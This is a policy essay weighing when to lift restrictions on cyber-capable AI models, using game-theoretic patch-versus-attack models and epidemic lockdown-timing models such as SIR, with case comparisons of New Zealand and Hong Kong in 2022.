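The comparison does help show which disagreements matter. Controlled access wins in 25% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for how quickly attackers find substitutes, and in 13% in the fastest quarter. The value placed on the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, makes a bigger difference. Controlled access wins in 32% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and in 7% in the highest. Two people who agree about attackers could therefore still choose different policies because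 they value those benefits differently.

### A race between patches and attacks

Commey treats the defenders' work as a single task. Landolt and colleagues break it into steps and let the attacker respond. In their model, a developer first chooses how many weeks before everyone else the defender gets a new AI model. Defender and attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action per week.

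The defender finds a flaw, writes a patch, tests it and ships it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker finds the flaw, writes a working attack and can then strike every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Each attempt at finding, writing or testing succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then choose the window that gives the defender the best result after subtracting a penalty for every week of delay.

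The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. For a single flaw, and leaving aside attacks derived from a shipped patch, their rates imply these averages:

| AI models in use | Attacker has a working attack after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
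| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three, and users install patches no faster. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 in the game's units. Giving the newer model to the defender alone puts the defender ahead in the race.

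Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead under equal access to the defender's longer series of steps, but their rates suggest that the attacker also led because attack skills improved more than patching skills. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender's series of steps was just as long, yet the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, before the attacker had a working attack at 39. The attacker took the lead when the weekly chance of writing an attack rose from 4% to 26%, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only a little more than tripled. Whether equal access helps defenders therefore depends partly on which skills a new model improves most. A model that made testing and installing patches much faster could help them even if attackers had it too.

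For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window with two flaws is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. The length also depends on the assumed loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not base on public data. They picked a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, and they say that their calibration supports early access but does not determine exactly how long it should last.

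The success rates are the weakest part of the calibration. Nobody has measured how often each AI model completes these steps in a week of real work. Landolt and colleagues instead used one language model, GPT-5.1, to simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert estimated the rates from benchmark results and developers' reports.

When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates by as much as the personas disagreed, a window remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of cases for each step between models. But the five personas all come from one model and are likely to share its mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates how wrong the rates could be.

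### What happens if attackers find a substitute during the window

The game assumes that attackers keep the previous model until the window closes and cannot steal the new one or get an equivalent from a rival. This makes the window look better than it would be in practice, and Commey's rates allow a rough estimate of how much. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2.2 a year, there is a 64% chance that they will have one before the 24 weeks end, and the defender's advantage lasts about 15 weeks on average. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year, the chance is 35% and the average advantage is about 19 weeks.

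| | Commey | *The Oracle's Gambit* |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers have during the window | A substitute, from a random date | The previous model throughout |
| Who gets early access | Selected defenders, who protect only part of the whole | The defender, treated as one player |
| How protection comes about | One random delay | Four steps, then gradual installation |
| Whether patches can help attackers | No | Yes |
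| Opportunistic misuse after release | A separate cost | Left out |
| Benefits of release to other users | Counted for each policy | Only through the cost of delay |
| When a window is best | In 31% of input combinations | In 80–95% of draws for each step between models |

The percentages in the last row come from different kinds of test, but the assumptions in the rows above explain much of the gap between them. Few alternatives would do better than a window that excludes every attacker and includes every defender. In Commey's model, a window loses value once attackers have other routes or the selected defenders maintain only a small part of the software people use.

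In each model, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and high capability on both sides does not make up for the lack of a lead. Each model also omits something that would count against a window. In Commey's, defenders can ship patches without teaching attackers anything, whereas in the game a patch also gives attackers clues.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the most visible substitutes. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. Commey reports both figures but notes that AISI has not published a breakdown by model for the earlier period and has tested longer attacks on only a handful of simulated networks. GLM-5.3 later came out within six months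 of the restricted release of Mythos Preview, which fits the newer range.

Some of these substitutes are also very cheap to run. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These estimates exclude the operator's time and any hardware.

The lag measures the time between the releases of two models with similar test scores, whereas s describes when a particular group of attackers can do a particular job. Those attackers may be able to do it sooner or later than the lag suggests, so the lag can't simply be used to set s. The example above uses a rate of 2.2 a year, which corresponds to a lag of five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range. Setting s from the ends of that range would give defenders a 43% or 52% chance of finishing first.

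Attackers may need longer than the lag suggests. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which few criminal groups have ready. Attackers also need time to connect a new model to their tools. If open-weight developers improve their models partly by training them on the answers of hosted models, they will find it harder to imitate one that only selected partners can use. The lag measured on publicly available models would then be shorter than the lag for a restricted one.

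Attackers may also be quicker because they can steal a copy, buy access through an intermediary or build something themselves, without waiting for anyone to publish weights. The rates of independent routes add up, so a group with a rate of 2.2 per year for open weights and 0.5 for theft has a total rate of 2.7, which means an average wait of about four and a half months.

A published AI model also reaches defenders on the same day as attackers. Commey's condition compares how quickly the two groups find substitutes, so a shorter open-weight lag may raise both rates without changing the difference between them. His model treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, so it does not capture this well. In practice, the groups differ after publication in how fast they can put the AI model to use, and no one has published a measurement of that.

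### Why a developer may release too early

Even a developer that knew the best date might release before it, for fear that a rival would go first. Tan examines this fear in an extreme setting, a two-player race to deploy human-level AI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the player who deploys first gets a share 1 − S and the other gets S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

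going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Going first has the higher expected payoff whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π]. A planner who counted both players' gains and losses would deploy only when V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with a probability of 90%, and the second player gets nothing.

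| Condition for deploying | Lowest value of V if a disaster costs each player 200 | The same, if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats going second | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| The first player expects a gain overall | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| The two players together expect a gain | 55.6 | 100 |

When V lies between 11.1 and 33.3, each player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it by raising the value needed to justify deployment but not the value at which players deploy. Tan doesn't predict when players will deploy, but if the technology's value rises over time, a lower deployment threshold means earlier deployment.

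The pressure to deploy first grows if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's only 80%, and a disaster would cause a loss of 200. Going first then appears to avoid an expected loss of 20, more than the deployment cost of 10. Each player would deploy its system to stop the other, even if the system had no commercial value. Unlike in the symmetric case, a worse disaster makes both players hurry more.

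In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of failure either way. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the decision to wait. It would matter if a player's restraint led the rival to wait and test for longer. Tan accepts that a player who can verify that the rival is far behind has time to be careful. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Unlike Tan's players, who are already racing, the players in that model choose before the race begins.

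The winner-take-all assumption also fits the cyber models of 2026 poorly, since several companies sell them at the same time. In the example where the disaster causes a loss of 200, if the second player gets a quarter of the value, going first is worthwhile only when V is above 22.2. If the second player gets 40%, that threshold rises to 55.6, the same as the planner's, and the race no longer causes early deployment. For this reason, Tan proposes agreements to share the winnings. His other remedy is to charge only the first player if it deploys without a safety certificate, because a charge on one player does not cancel out. The charge would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster, and he concedes that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. Smaller charges would still help against disasters that people survive.

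With ordinary cyberattacks, Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler reason for early adoption is enough: the developer bears only part of the damage but loses sales while it waits. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that weighs its private cost of delay may choose a shorter window than is best for society.

A developer that expects a rival to publish a comparable model next month has little reason to keep its own model restricted until then, unless the defenders it has selected can finish useful work in the meantime.

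Commercial interests can lead a developer to release a model too late or too early. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns subscriptions and collects usage data whether or not its restrictions give defenders extra time. Such a company may keep control for longer than is good for society, while one that wants its open model to become the industry standard may publish too soon. The date a developer chooses is therefore poor evidence of when release would be safest, unless the developer also shows whom the delay held back and what defenders completed during it.

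## What epidemic models say about lifting restrictions

When a new influenza virus spread beyond Mexico in 2009, many schools closed after noticing their first infection. When they reopened and someone brought the virus back, almost every pupil could still catch it, so the new outbreak was likely to be nearly as large as the one the closure had interrupted. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) uses this case to show that a restriction can postpone infections without preventing them, although the closures did give health authorities time to prepare. In Britain, the summer holidays began after the virus had already spread widely. They split the epidemic into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced the total number of infections, because fewer people could still catch the virus when schools reopened.

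### The infection model

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into three groups. S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, I is the share who have it and can pass it on, and R is the share who have recovered and are immune. The shares change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

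dR/dt = γI

β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. If people stay infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1 a day. New infections depend on S multiplied by I, so they become rare when few people are infected or when few are left to infect.

The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. As people become immune, the susceptible share, S, falls, and so does the effective reproduction number, R₀ · S. Infections increase while the effective number is above one and decrease once it is below one, which happens when S drops below 1/R₀. The herd-immunity threshold is the share of people who are immune when S equals 1/R₀. This share is 1 − 1/R₀, or 60% for an R₀ of 2.5.

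An uncontrolled epidemic goes well past this threshold, because a large number of people are infected when it gets there and each of them still infects almost one other person. The total follows from dividing the second equation by the first, which shows that S + I − ln(S)/R₀ stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start it is almost exactly 1, since nearly everyone is susceptible. At the end nobody is infected, so the share who escaped infection solves

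S_end = e^(−R₀(1 − S_end))

With an R₀ of 2.5, about 11% of people are still susceptible when the epidemic ends (S_end), so about 89% catch the disease. The same constant gives the height of the peak, when 40% of people are still susceptible (S) and 23% are infected (I).

Now suppose a government imposes a strict lockdown after the first few cases and lifts it some months later. If nearly everyone is still susceptible and a few infections remain or arrive from abroad, the calculation starts from the same point, and about 89% of the population still catches the disease, only later. If half the population gains full immunity by vaccination during the lockdown, about 19% of the whole population catches the disease after reopening.

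| Immune before reopening | Reproduction number on reopening | Infected afterwards | Highest share infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 89% | 23% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 57% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 1.0 | Almost none | Almost none |

Vaccinating half the population also protects the other half, of whom 37% catch the disease instead of 89%. The peak in infections falls by a larger proportion than the total, to about a twentieth of its height without vaccination, so a government that reopens somewhat below the threshold may still avoid a hospital crisis.

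### How a temporary restriction can lower total harm

Even without a vaccine, a restriction can prevent some infections by reducing overshoot, which is the share of the population infected after the peak, beyond the herd-immunity threshold. With an R₀ of 2.5, overshoot is 29% of the population. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proves that overshoot in this model never exceeds about 30% and is largest when R₀ is about 2.15. When R₀ is higher, more people catch the disease overall, but most of them do so before the peak.

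Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where the virus spread with few restrictions. From an estimated R₀ of 2.3, they calculated an overshoot of 29%, close to the 30% suggested by antibody data. The match is weaker than it looks because, for that R₀, the model predicts that 57% of people are infected by the peak and 86% by the end, whereas the data give about 36% and 66%. Infections in Manaus stopped growing much earlier than the model predicts, perhaps because people became more careful or because those with the most contacts caught the virus first.

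A restriction can also save lives by keeping the peak within hospital capacity. Suppose 2% of the people infected at any moment need a hospital bed, and there are three beds for every 1,000 people. Hospitals have enough beds as long as no more than 15% of the population is infected at once. An uncontrolled peak of 23% would leave a third of the patients who need a bed without one. A restriction that kept the peak at 12% would leave none without a bed, even if nearly as many people caught the disease in the end.

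Finally, a restriction gives researchers and health services time to develop and distribute vaccines or treatments. A treatment that halves an infected person's risk of dying halves the number of deaths, even if 89% of people still catch the disease.

The best date is different for each of these three aims. The next table assumes an R₀ of 2.5 and a single perfect lockdown, which stops all transmission and lasts until only a few infections remain.

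| Share who have caught the disease when lockdown begins | Total by the end | Highest share infected at once |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 89% | 23% |
| 1% | 89% | 23% |
| 21% | 83% | 12% |
| 40% | 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 23% |

Locking down at 1% changes neither figure, but it postpones the most infections and so leaves the most time for a vaccine. Locking down at 21% gives the lowest peak, because the waves before the lockdown and after reopening are equally high. Waiting until 60% eliminates overshoot, but by then hospitals have been through the worst of the epidemic.

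### Timing a single restriction

Real lockdowns are imperfect, and people will not tolerate them for long. Di Lauro and colleagues simulate a lockdown that blocks four out of five transmissions, lasts twice as long as a typical infection, and can be used only once. The best start dates come in the same order: at the first sign of infection to gain time, later to lower the peak, and shortly before the peak to minimise total infections.

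They recommend restricting early if better treatments or other measures are on the way, and otherwise holding the restriction in reserve until it will do the most good. To tell whether a restriction is really temporary, they suggest that policymakers ask whether they would keep it if infections stayed as high as they are now and would rise without it. If policymakers would lift it anyway, it is a single, temporary restriction, and its timing matters.

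Imposing a restriction on the same date across a whole country can lose much of its benefit. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities whose epidemics peaked at different times. When each community timed the restriction by its own infections, the total share of people infected fell from 75% to 63%. Using the same date everywhere reduced infections much less, because the epidemic was already over in some communities and had barely begun in others.

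In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) derive which restriction of a fixed length most reduces the peak number of people infected at once. If the restriction can last long enough, the government first holds the number of infected people constant, so the number of susceptible people falls at a steady rate, and then stops all transmission for the remaining time. In their example, with an R₀ of 3, an infectious period of two weeks and a restriction of 28 days, the best policy lowers the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. A simpler restriction of constant strictness does almost as well.

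But if the government starts one week late, the peak is barely lower than with no restriction. Early in such an epidemic, infections grow about 2.7-fold in a week, so a small error in the date leads to a large error in the number of people infected. Starting a week early also does harm, because a large second wave follows when the restriction ends. It is less harmful than starting late, since some people have become immune in the meantime and the government still has time to respond. Because the restriction's length is fixed, any error in the start date shifts the lifting date by the same amount.

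Morris and colleagues point out that when a restriction can last only a limited time and is meant to lower the peak of infections, the best policy always leaves a second peak as high as the first. By that standard, a government that reopens and sees no rebound should have imposed its restrictions sooner. A government waiting for a vaccine or trying to eliminate the disease would judge a rebound differently.

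In practice the errors would probably be worse, since the calculation assumes that the government knows R₀ and the current number of infections exactly. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control*, which studies restrictions of varying strength, also finds that the best timing is often highly sensitive to the model's parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a weak measure that people can sustain throughout the epidemic. A lasting 25% cut in transmission adds little to a perfectly timed lockdown, but it slows the growth of infections, which makes starting the lockdown late much less harmful.

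Another remedy is to tie restrictions to the state of the epidemic instead of the calendar. *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* derives a rule that sets the restriction from the current levels of susceptible (S) and infected (I) people. Unlike a schedule fixed in advance, this rule still gives guidance once the epidemic departs from the forecast. *Optimization strategies of human mobility during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review by Biswas and Mandal (2021), describes a model of Ontario in which the government tightened or relaxed distancing according to the need for intensive care. This worked better than a restriction of fixed length and potentially required less time under restrictions. The weakness of such rules is that governments learn the current state of an epidemic late.

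### Weighing deaths against lost output

The models so far treat the cost of a restriction only as a limit on its length. Lippi, Alvarez and Argente (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, put a price on it. Their planner chooses the share of people to lock down, L, at each moment so as to minimise

∫₀^∞ e^(−(r+ν)t) · [w · L · (S + I) + v · φ(I) · I] dt

The first term in the square brackets is the output lost when people cannot work, where w is output per person. It covers only susceptible and infected people, because an antibody test lets recovered people return to work. In the second term, φ(I) is the rate at which infected people die and v is the value placed on preventing a death. The discount rate is r, and ν is the rate at which a vaccine and cure might arrive, with an average wait of 18 months.

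The risk of death rises as hospitals fill up, from 1% when almost no one is infected to 3% when 40% of the population is, or 1% plus 5% of the share infected. Preventing a death is worth 20 times annual output per person, or about $1.3 million. If 1% of people are infected at the start, the planner begins a lockdown two weeks later. It covers 60% of the population after a month and 20% after three months. The lockdown ends after about four months, by which time enough people are immune for infections to keep falling without it.

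The lockdown costs 8% of a year's output. Including deaths, the epidemic costs just under 30%, compared with 38% if the planner does nothing. The published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2021), gives a slightly milder policy, which covers almost half the population after a month and lasts just under four months.

Nearly all the benefit of a lockdown comes from protecting hospitals. If the risk of death stays at 1% however many people are infected, the best policy is essentially no lockdown. A lockdown would then only reduce overshoot and buy time for a cure, which at the assumed rate has only about a 20% chance of arriving within four months. Waiting would be far more attractive if a vaccine were certain to arrive soon.

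The length of the lockdown also depends heavily on v. Lippi and colleagues chose a low value because most victims were old, but they acknowledge that typical estimates are nearer 150 times annual output per person. At 80 times, the lockdown stays at its maximum strictness for about eight months, so the four-month result depends on their valuation as much as on the disease.

In Lippi and colleagues' model, a planner without an antibody test lifts the lockdown sooner and more abruptly, because more and more of the people in lockdown have recovered and can no longer infect anyone. With a test, these people can leave first while the lockdown continues for the others. The estimated value of the test is about 2% of a year's output.

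### Why reopening can bring a sudden rise

Infections can fall steadily under a restriction and then grow rapidly after a modest relaxation. Suppose R₀ is 2.5, nearly everyone is susceptible, and each round of transmission takes five days. If restrictions reduce transmission to 36% of its normal level, the reproduction number is 0.9, and 1,000 new infections per round fall to about 350 after ten rounds, or 50 days. If the government lets transmission rise to 50% of normal, the reproduction number is 1.25, and the same 1,000 grow to about 9,300 over that period. The growth compounds with every round because the reproduction number is now above one, even though the virus and the population have not changed.

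Officials see a rise in infections only after a delay, because people take days to develop symptoms, get a test and receive the result. Hospital admissions and deaths rise later still. If infections double every four days and reports are twelve days behind, there are eight times as many new infections as reported. A government that then restores the restriction must wait again to see any effect.

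*Agent-Level Pandemic Simulation (ALPS) for Analyzing Effects of Lockdown Measures* (Srivastava, 2020) illustrates both problems by simulating 900 people. A lockdown imposed on day 5 took about 10 to 12 days to show results. When it stayed in place, 3% of people died, compared with 11% without a lockdown. When it ended on day 30, infections rose again and deaths were similar to those without a lockdown. These percentages come from single runs that assume 5 to 10% of infections are fatal, far above the 0.5 to 1% that Di Lauro and colleagues give for COVID-19, so they are not estimates for that disease.

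A new variant can raise the reproduction number even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 65% of people are immune to a virus with an R₀ of 2.5. The reproduction number is about 0.9, and the government can lift every restriction safely. If a variant with an R₀ of 5 arrives, the herd immunity threshold rises from 60% to 80%, and the reproduction number rises to 1.75. About 25% of the population would then catch the disease. The wave would be larger if the variant could infect people who were immune to the old virus.

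Restrictions may affect whether such a variant appears at all. In *Modelling and optimal control of multi strain epidemics, with application to COVID-19*, a policy that prevents about 60% of contacts from the outset and relaxes slowly also inhibits the emergence of a second strain. When control begins only after the second strain has emerged, it has to start close to a full lockdown. A single country gains less from early restrictions than in the model, because variants also arrive from abroad.

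### New Zealand and Hong Kong in 2022

New Zealand and Hong Kong had both kept COVID-19 rare for two years, so few people in either place had immunity from infection when the Omicron variant spread in early 2022. The two places differed greatly in how many of their oldest residents had been vaccinated. The case and death figures below are approximate official counts through May 2022.

| | New Zealand | Hong Kong |
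|---|---|---|
| People over 80 at the start of the wave | Nearly all vaccinated | Most unvaccinated |
| Recorded cases | Over 1 million, more than 20% of the population | 1.2 million, about 16% of the population |
| Recorded deaths in 2022 | 1,100, or just over 200 per million people | 9,000, or about 1,200 per million people |

Hong Kong recorded between five and six times as many deaths per person as New Zealand, although New Zealand recorded more cases per person. The SIR calculation does not capture this difference because it treats vaccinated people as fully immune. Against Omicron, vaccines were much better at preventing death than infection. A country could therefore reopen with a reproduction number well above one and still avoid most of the deaths if the people at greatest risk were protected. Average vaccine coverage was a poor guide to whether they were. Well over half of Hong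 Kong's residents had received two doses before the wave, but coverage was lowest among the oldest.

Death rates within Hong Kong support the same explanation. Among older residents, the unvaccinated died at a far higher rate than those with at least two doses. Frailty may explain some of this gap, since many of the unvaccinated lived in care homes and were already in poor health.

The two places differed in other ways that could have affected deaths. Hong Kong has an older population, much more crowded housing and large care homes where the virus spread quickly. Its hospitals ran out of room, which raises the risk of death for everyone. Many residents had received CoronaVac, and two doses of it protected older people less well than two doses of the Pfizer vaccine, which New Zealand used almost exclusively. Recorded cases also depend on how many people take a test and report the result, so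 the true difference in infections is uncertain.

Of the two governments, only New Zealand's chose to reopen. It relaxed its rules in steps and began opening the border at the end of February, when infections were already rising. In Hong Kong, the virus got past the existing controls, and the government tightened them in response. Hong Kong's deaths show what can happen when a restriction fails before the most vulnerable people have protection, but they don't show how a planned reopening on the same date would have gone.

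## Where the comparison with a pandemic fails for AI

Mainland China kept COVID-19 rare for about two years, then lifted its restrictions in December 2022 while many of its oldest people were still unvaccinated. A devastating wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, treat this as a warning about restricted AI models. They support early access for selected defenders, as with Mythos Preview, but argue that the time gained is wasted unless somebody uses it to protect the organisations most at risk. Their comparison pairs the pandemic response with cyber defence:

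| In the pandemic | In cyber defence |
|---|---|
| Quarantine slows infection | Restricted access keeps a capability from most attackers for a time |
| Patients arrive faster than hospitals can treat them | AI finds flaws faster than people can test and install patches |
| Researchers develop vaccines | Developers build AI tools that write patches and rank flaws by urgency |
| The most vulnerable get vaccines first | Energy, water and transport suppliers get help first, along with makers of widely shared software |
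| Health services deliver vaccines | Engineers install the tools at hospitals, utilities and ports |

Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, which funded COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. An American health research agency has set a small precedent by investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

Other writers have used the pandemic to argue for acting early. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) likens the present to February 2020, when few people expected a virus to change their lives within weeks. PPC Land quotes the AI researcher Schrittwieser, who recalls that politicians and journalists treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after exponential trends had made it obvious. holo.mg's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* quotes Samuel, of Vox,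 who wanted to slow AI development so that a spike in progress would not overwhelm society, as quarantine kept a spike in cases from overwhelming hospitals.

Together, these arguments support restricting a dangerous capability before harm is visible, using the time gained to build protection, and lifting the restrictions once measurements show that the protection is good enough. This approach is sensible for many diseases, but whether it suits an AI release depends on how the harm arises.

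Critics of Shumer's essay rejected the comparison for broader reasons. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening* (2026) summarises one reply, that COVID-19 threatened everyone at once while AI will affect one sector after another. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation and liability shape the spread of AI. Both replies concern AI's effect on the economy, but Pavón's point also matters for release decisions because a virus, unlike an AI system, has no owner who can choose its first users or switch it off.

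### Protection comes from repair

People who recover from an infection are often immune for a while without doing anything further, but a company that has been hacked stays vulnerable to the same attack until someone fixes the flaw. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* describes attackers who used the same flaw twice within eight days because nobody had fixed it after the first attack.

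An uncontrolled epidemic ends because it runs out of people to infect, and a government that can impose only one short lockdown can reduce total infections by waiting until many people are immune. A developer has no such reason to delay restricting an AI capability. If victims do not fix the weaknesses that were exploited, early misuse leaves later misuse just as easy, so the case for restricting early is stronger than for a disease. The developer also cannot lift a restriction on the grounds that the harm has ended by itself.

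An infected person's antibodies mainly protect that person, but when a maintainer investigates an attack and writes a patch, the patch protects everyone who installs it. Defenders may also find the flaw before anyone is attacked. A small release can therefore produce far more protection than a small outbreak, provided that someone investigates what happens and distributes the patches.

### Attackers choose their targets

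Patching software at half of all companies may do nothing to protect the rest, whereas vaccinating half a population also protects the other half, because fewer people can pass the virus on.

Suppose criminals can make 1,000 attacks a month on 10,000 companies, half of which have installed a patch that stops the attack. If the criminals choose targets at random, 500 attacks succeed, and an unpatched company faces the same 10% monthly risk as it did before any company installed the patch. If they first scan for the flaw and attack only unpatched companies, all 1,000 attacks succeed and that risk doubles to 20%.

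Unpatched systems do not become safe once enough others are patched, so there is no equivalent of a herd-immunity threshold. A developer that ties release to average protection may open access while attackers still have plenty of easy targets. Release should instead depend on the protection of the weakest systems among those whose failure would do serious damage, which will usually mean waiting longer or giving those systems more help. Ee and Kraprayoon note that hospitals, utilities and port authorities have long underinvested in security and got by because skilled attackers were scarce. Cheap AI attacks would remove that protection.

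Attackers can also plan around the restriction. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Others may hold back a new method until restrictions are lifted and more targets are using the model. A quiet period under restriction is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a fall in infections under lockdown.

Unlike viruses, people can be deterred by punishment. Bernardi and colleagues list credible threats of punishment as one way to make harmful use less attractive. A developer that checks identities can close one customer's account and report a crime while everyone else keeps access. Where such checks work, they are a reason to open hosted access sooner than a comparison with lockdowns would suggest.

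### Incidents can multiply without spreading

Most victims of AI misuse do not pass the harm on. A person who loses money to an AI-written scam does not start scamming others, so the number of victims depends on how many capable attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. Harm of this kind has no reproduction number, but it can still grow exponentially if the number of attackers does.

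Suppose there are 100 incidents in week 0, and a restriction then prevents a quarter of those that would otherwise follow. If incidents cause further incidents, each one leads on average to 1.2 new incidents the next week without the restriction and 0.9 with it.

| Cause of the incidents | Week 10, unrestricted | Week 20, unrestricted | Week 10, restricted | Week 20, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
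| A constant number of users misuse the model | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| The number of such users grows by 20% a week | 619 | 3,834 | 464 | 2,875 |
| Each incident causes 1.2 more | 619 | 3,834 | 35 | 12 |

Over the 20 weeks, the restriction prevents 25% of the incidents if misuse is proportional to the number of users, and about 96% if misuse spreads. This assumes that spreading misuse does not run out of targets.

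Delaying a restriction also does far more damage when harm spreads by itself. If the developer imposes the restriction four weeks late, a constant group of users causes 100 extra incidents in total. With self-spreading harm, every later week has about three times as many incidents as it would have had without the delay.

Shumer and Schrittwieser write about exponential improvement in AI, which resembles the second row. Today's incidents do not cause tomorrow's, so preventing them early has no compounding benefit. For ordinary fraud, a developer can often open access, observe the harm and respond. It still has reason to act before harm appears if it might cross a threshold, if a single event would be catastrophic, or if it cannot withdraw the model.

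Relaxing restrictions slightly is also less risky when harm is proportional to use. In an epidemic, a small relaxation can push the reproduction number above one and make cases rise instead of fall. If AI misuse is proportional to use, admitting 10% more users of the same kind raises harm by 10%. The increase will be larger if the new users are more dangerous than the existing ones.

Before any restriction, the second and third rows are identical, so investigators cannot tell from a rising curve which kind of harm is occurring. They have to trace whether attackers are using passwords, data or computers taken from earlier victims. Some misuse will lie between the two kinds. If each incident leads to 0.3 others on average, every original incident produces 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, incidents in total. Harm is then larger than it first appears, but it does not keep growing by itself.

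Air pollution is a better model than contagion for most of these cases. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses methods developed for air pollution to study AI's effects on health. It separates a person's own use of AI from "ambient" exposure, which reaches people through institutions and other users whether or not they use AI themselves. Misuse of AI also harms people who have never used it. The paper adds that exposure to AI can pass through social networks, so its model still includes some contagion.

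### Nobody has a reliable count of cases

During a pandemic, health authorities can follow test results, hospital admissions and deaths. Each measure has gaps, but admissions remain informative even when people stop getting tested. AI misuse has no equally reliable measure. A company may not notice that someone has stolen its data, may not know whether the thief used AI, and may prefer not to report the theft. Reports could stay at 50 a month while incidents rose from 100 to 500 a month, if the share that victims report fell from half to a tenth.

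Developers' own records fill only part of the gap. Parikh and colleagues point out that data from AI platforms cover only active users and include no comparison population. They liken this to studying the effects of smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes. The records therefore omit people harmed by a model they never used.

Outsiders know even less. Bruce Schneier and David Lie note in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic reported 89% agreement between Mythos Preview and security contractors on the severity of 198 flaws. But the company did not publish how often the model reported flaws in sound code. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so the false-alarm rate would help show how useful Mythos Preview is to an unskilled attacker.

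A developer hosting a model has one advantage over a health authority, because it can record every request and search old records when someone discovers a new method of attack. However, these records seldom show what users did with the answers.

Rules that tighten or relax restrictions as case numbers change are less useful for AI than for a disease. A rise in incidents is a good reason to stop widening access, but a low count isn't enough to justify continuing. The developer needs conditions it can check directly, such as how many important systems have installed a patch and how long skilled testers take to break the safeguards.

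### Restrictions that cannot return and do not bind rivals

A government can reimpose a lockdown, though the public may tire of it. A developer can shut off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, faster than any government can lock down a country. This is a reason to open hosted access earlier than the pandemic comparison implies, at least when harm becomes apparent quickly and stops once access ends.

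Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot restore restrictions on it. A rule that reimposes restrictions when incidents rise therefore cannot work, and the evidence for lifting them has to come before publication. Weights released to a limited group can also become public by accident. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

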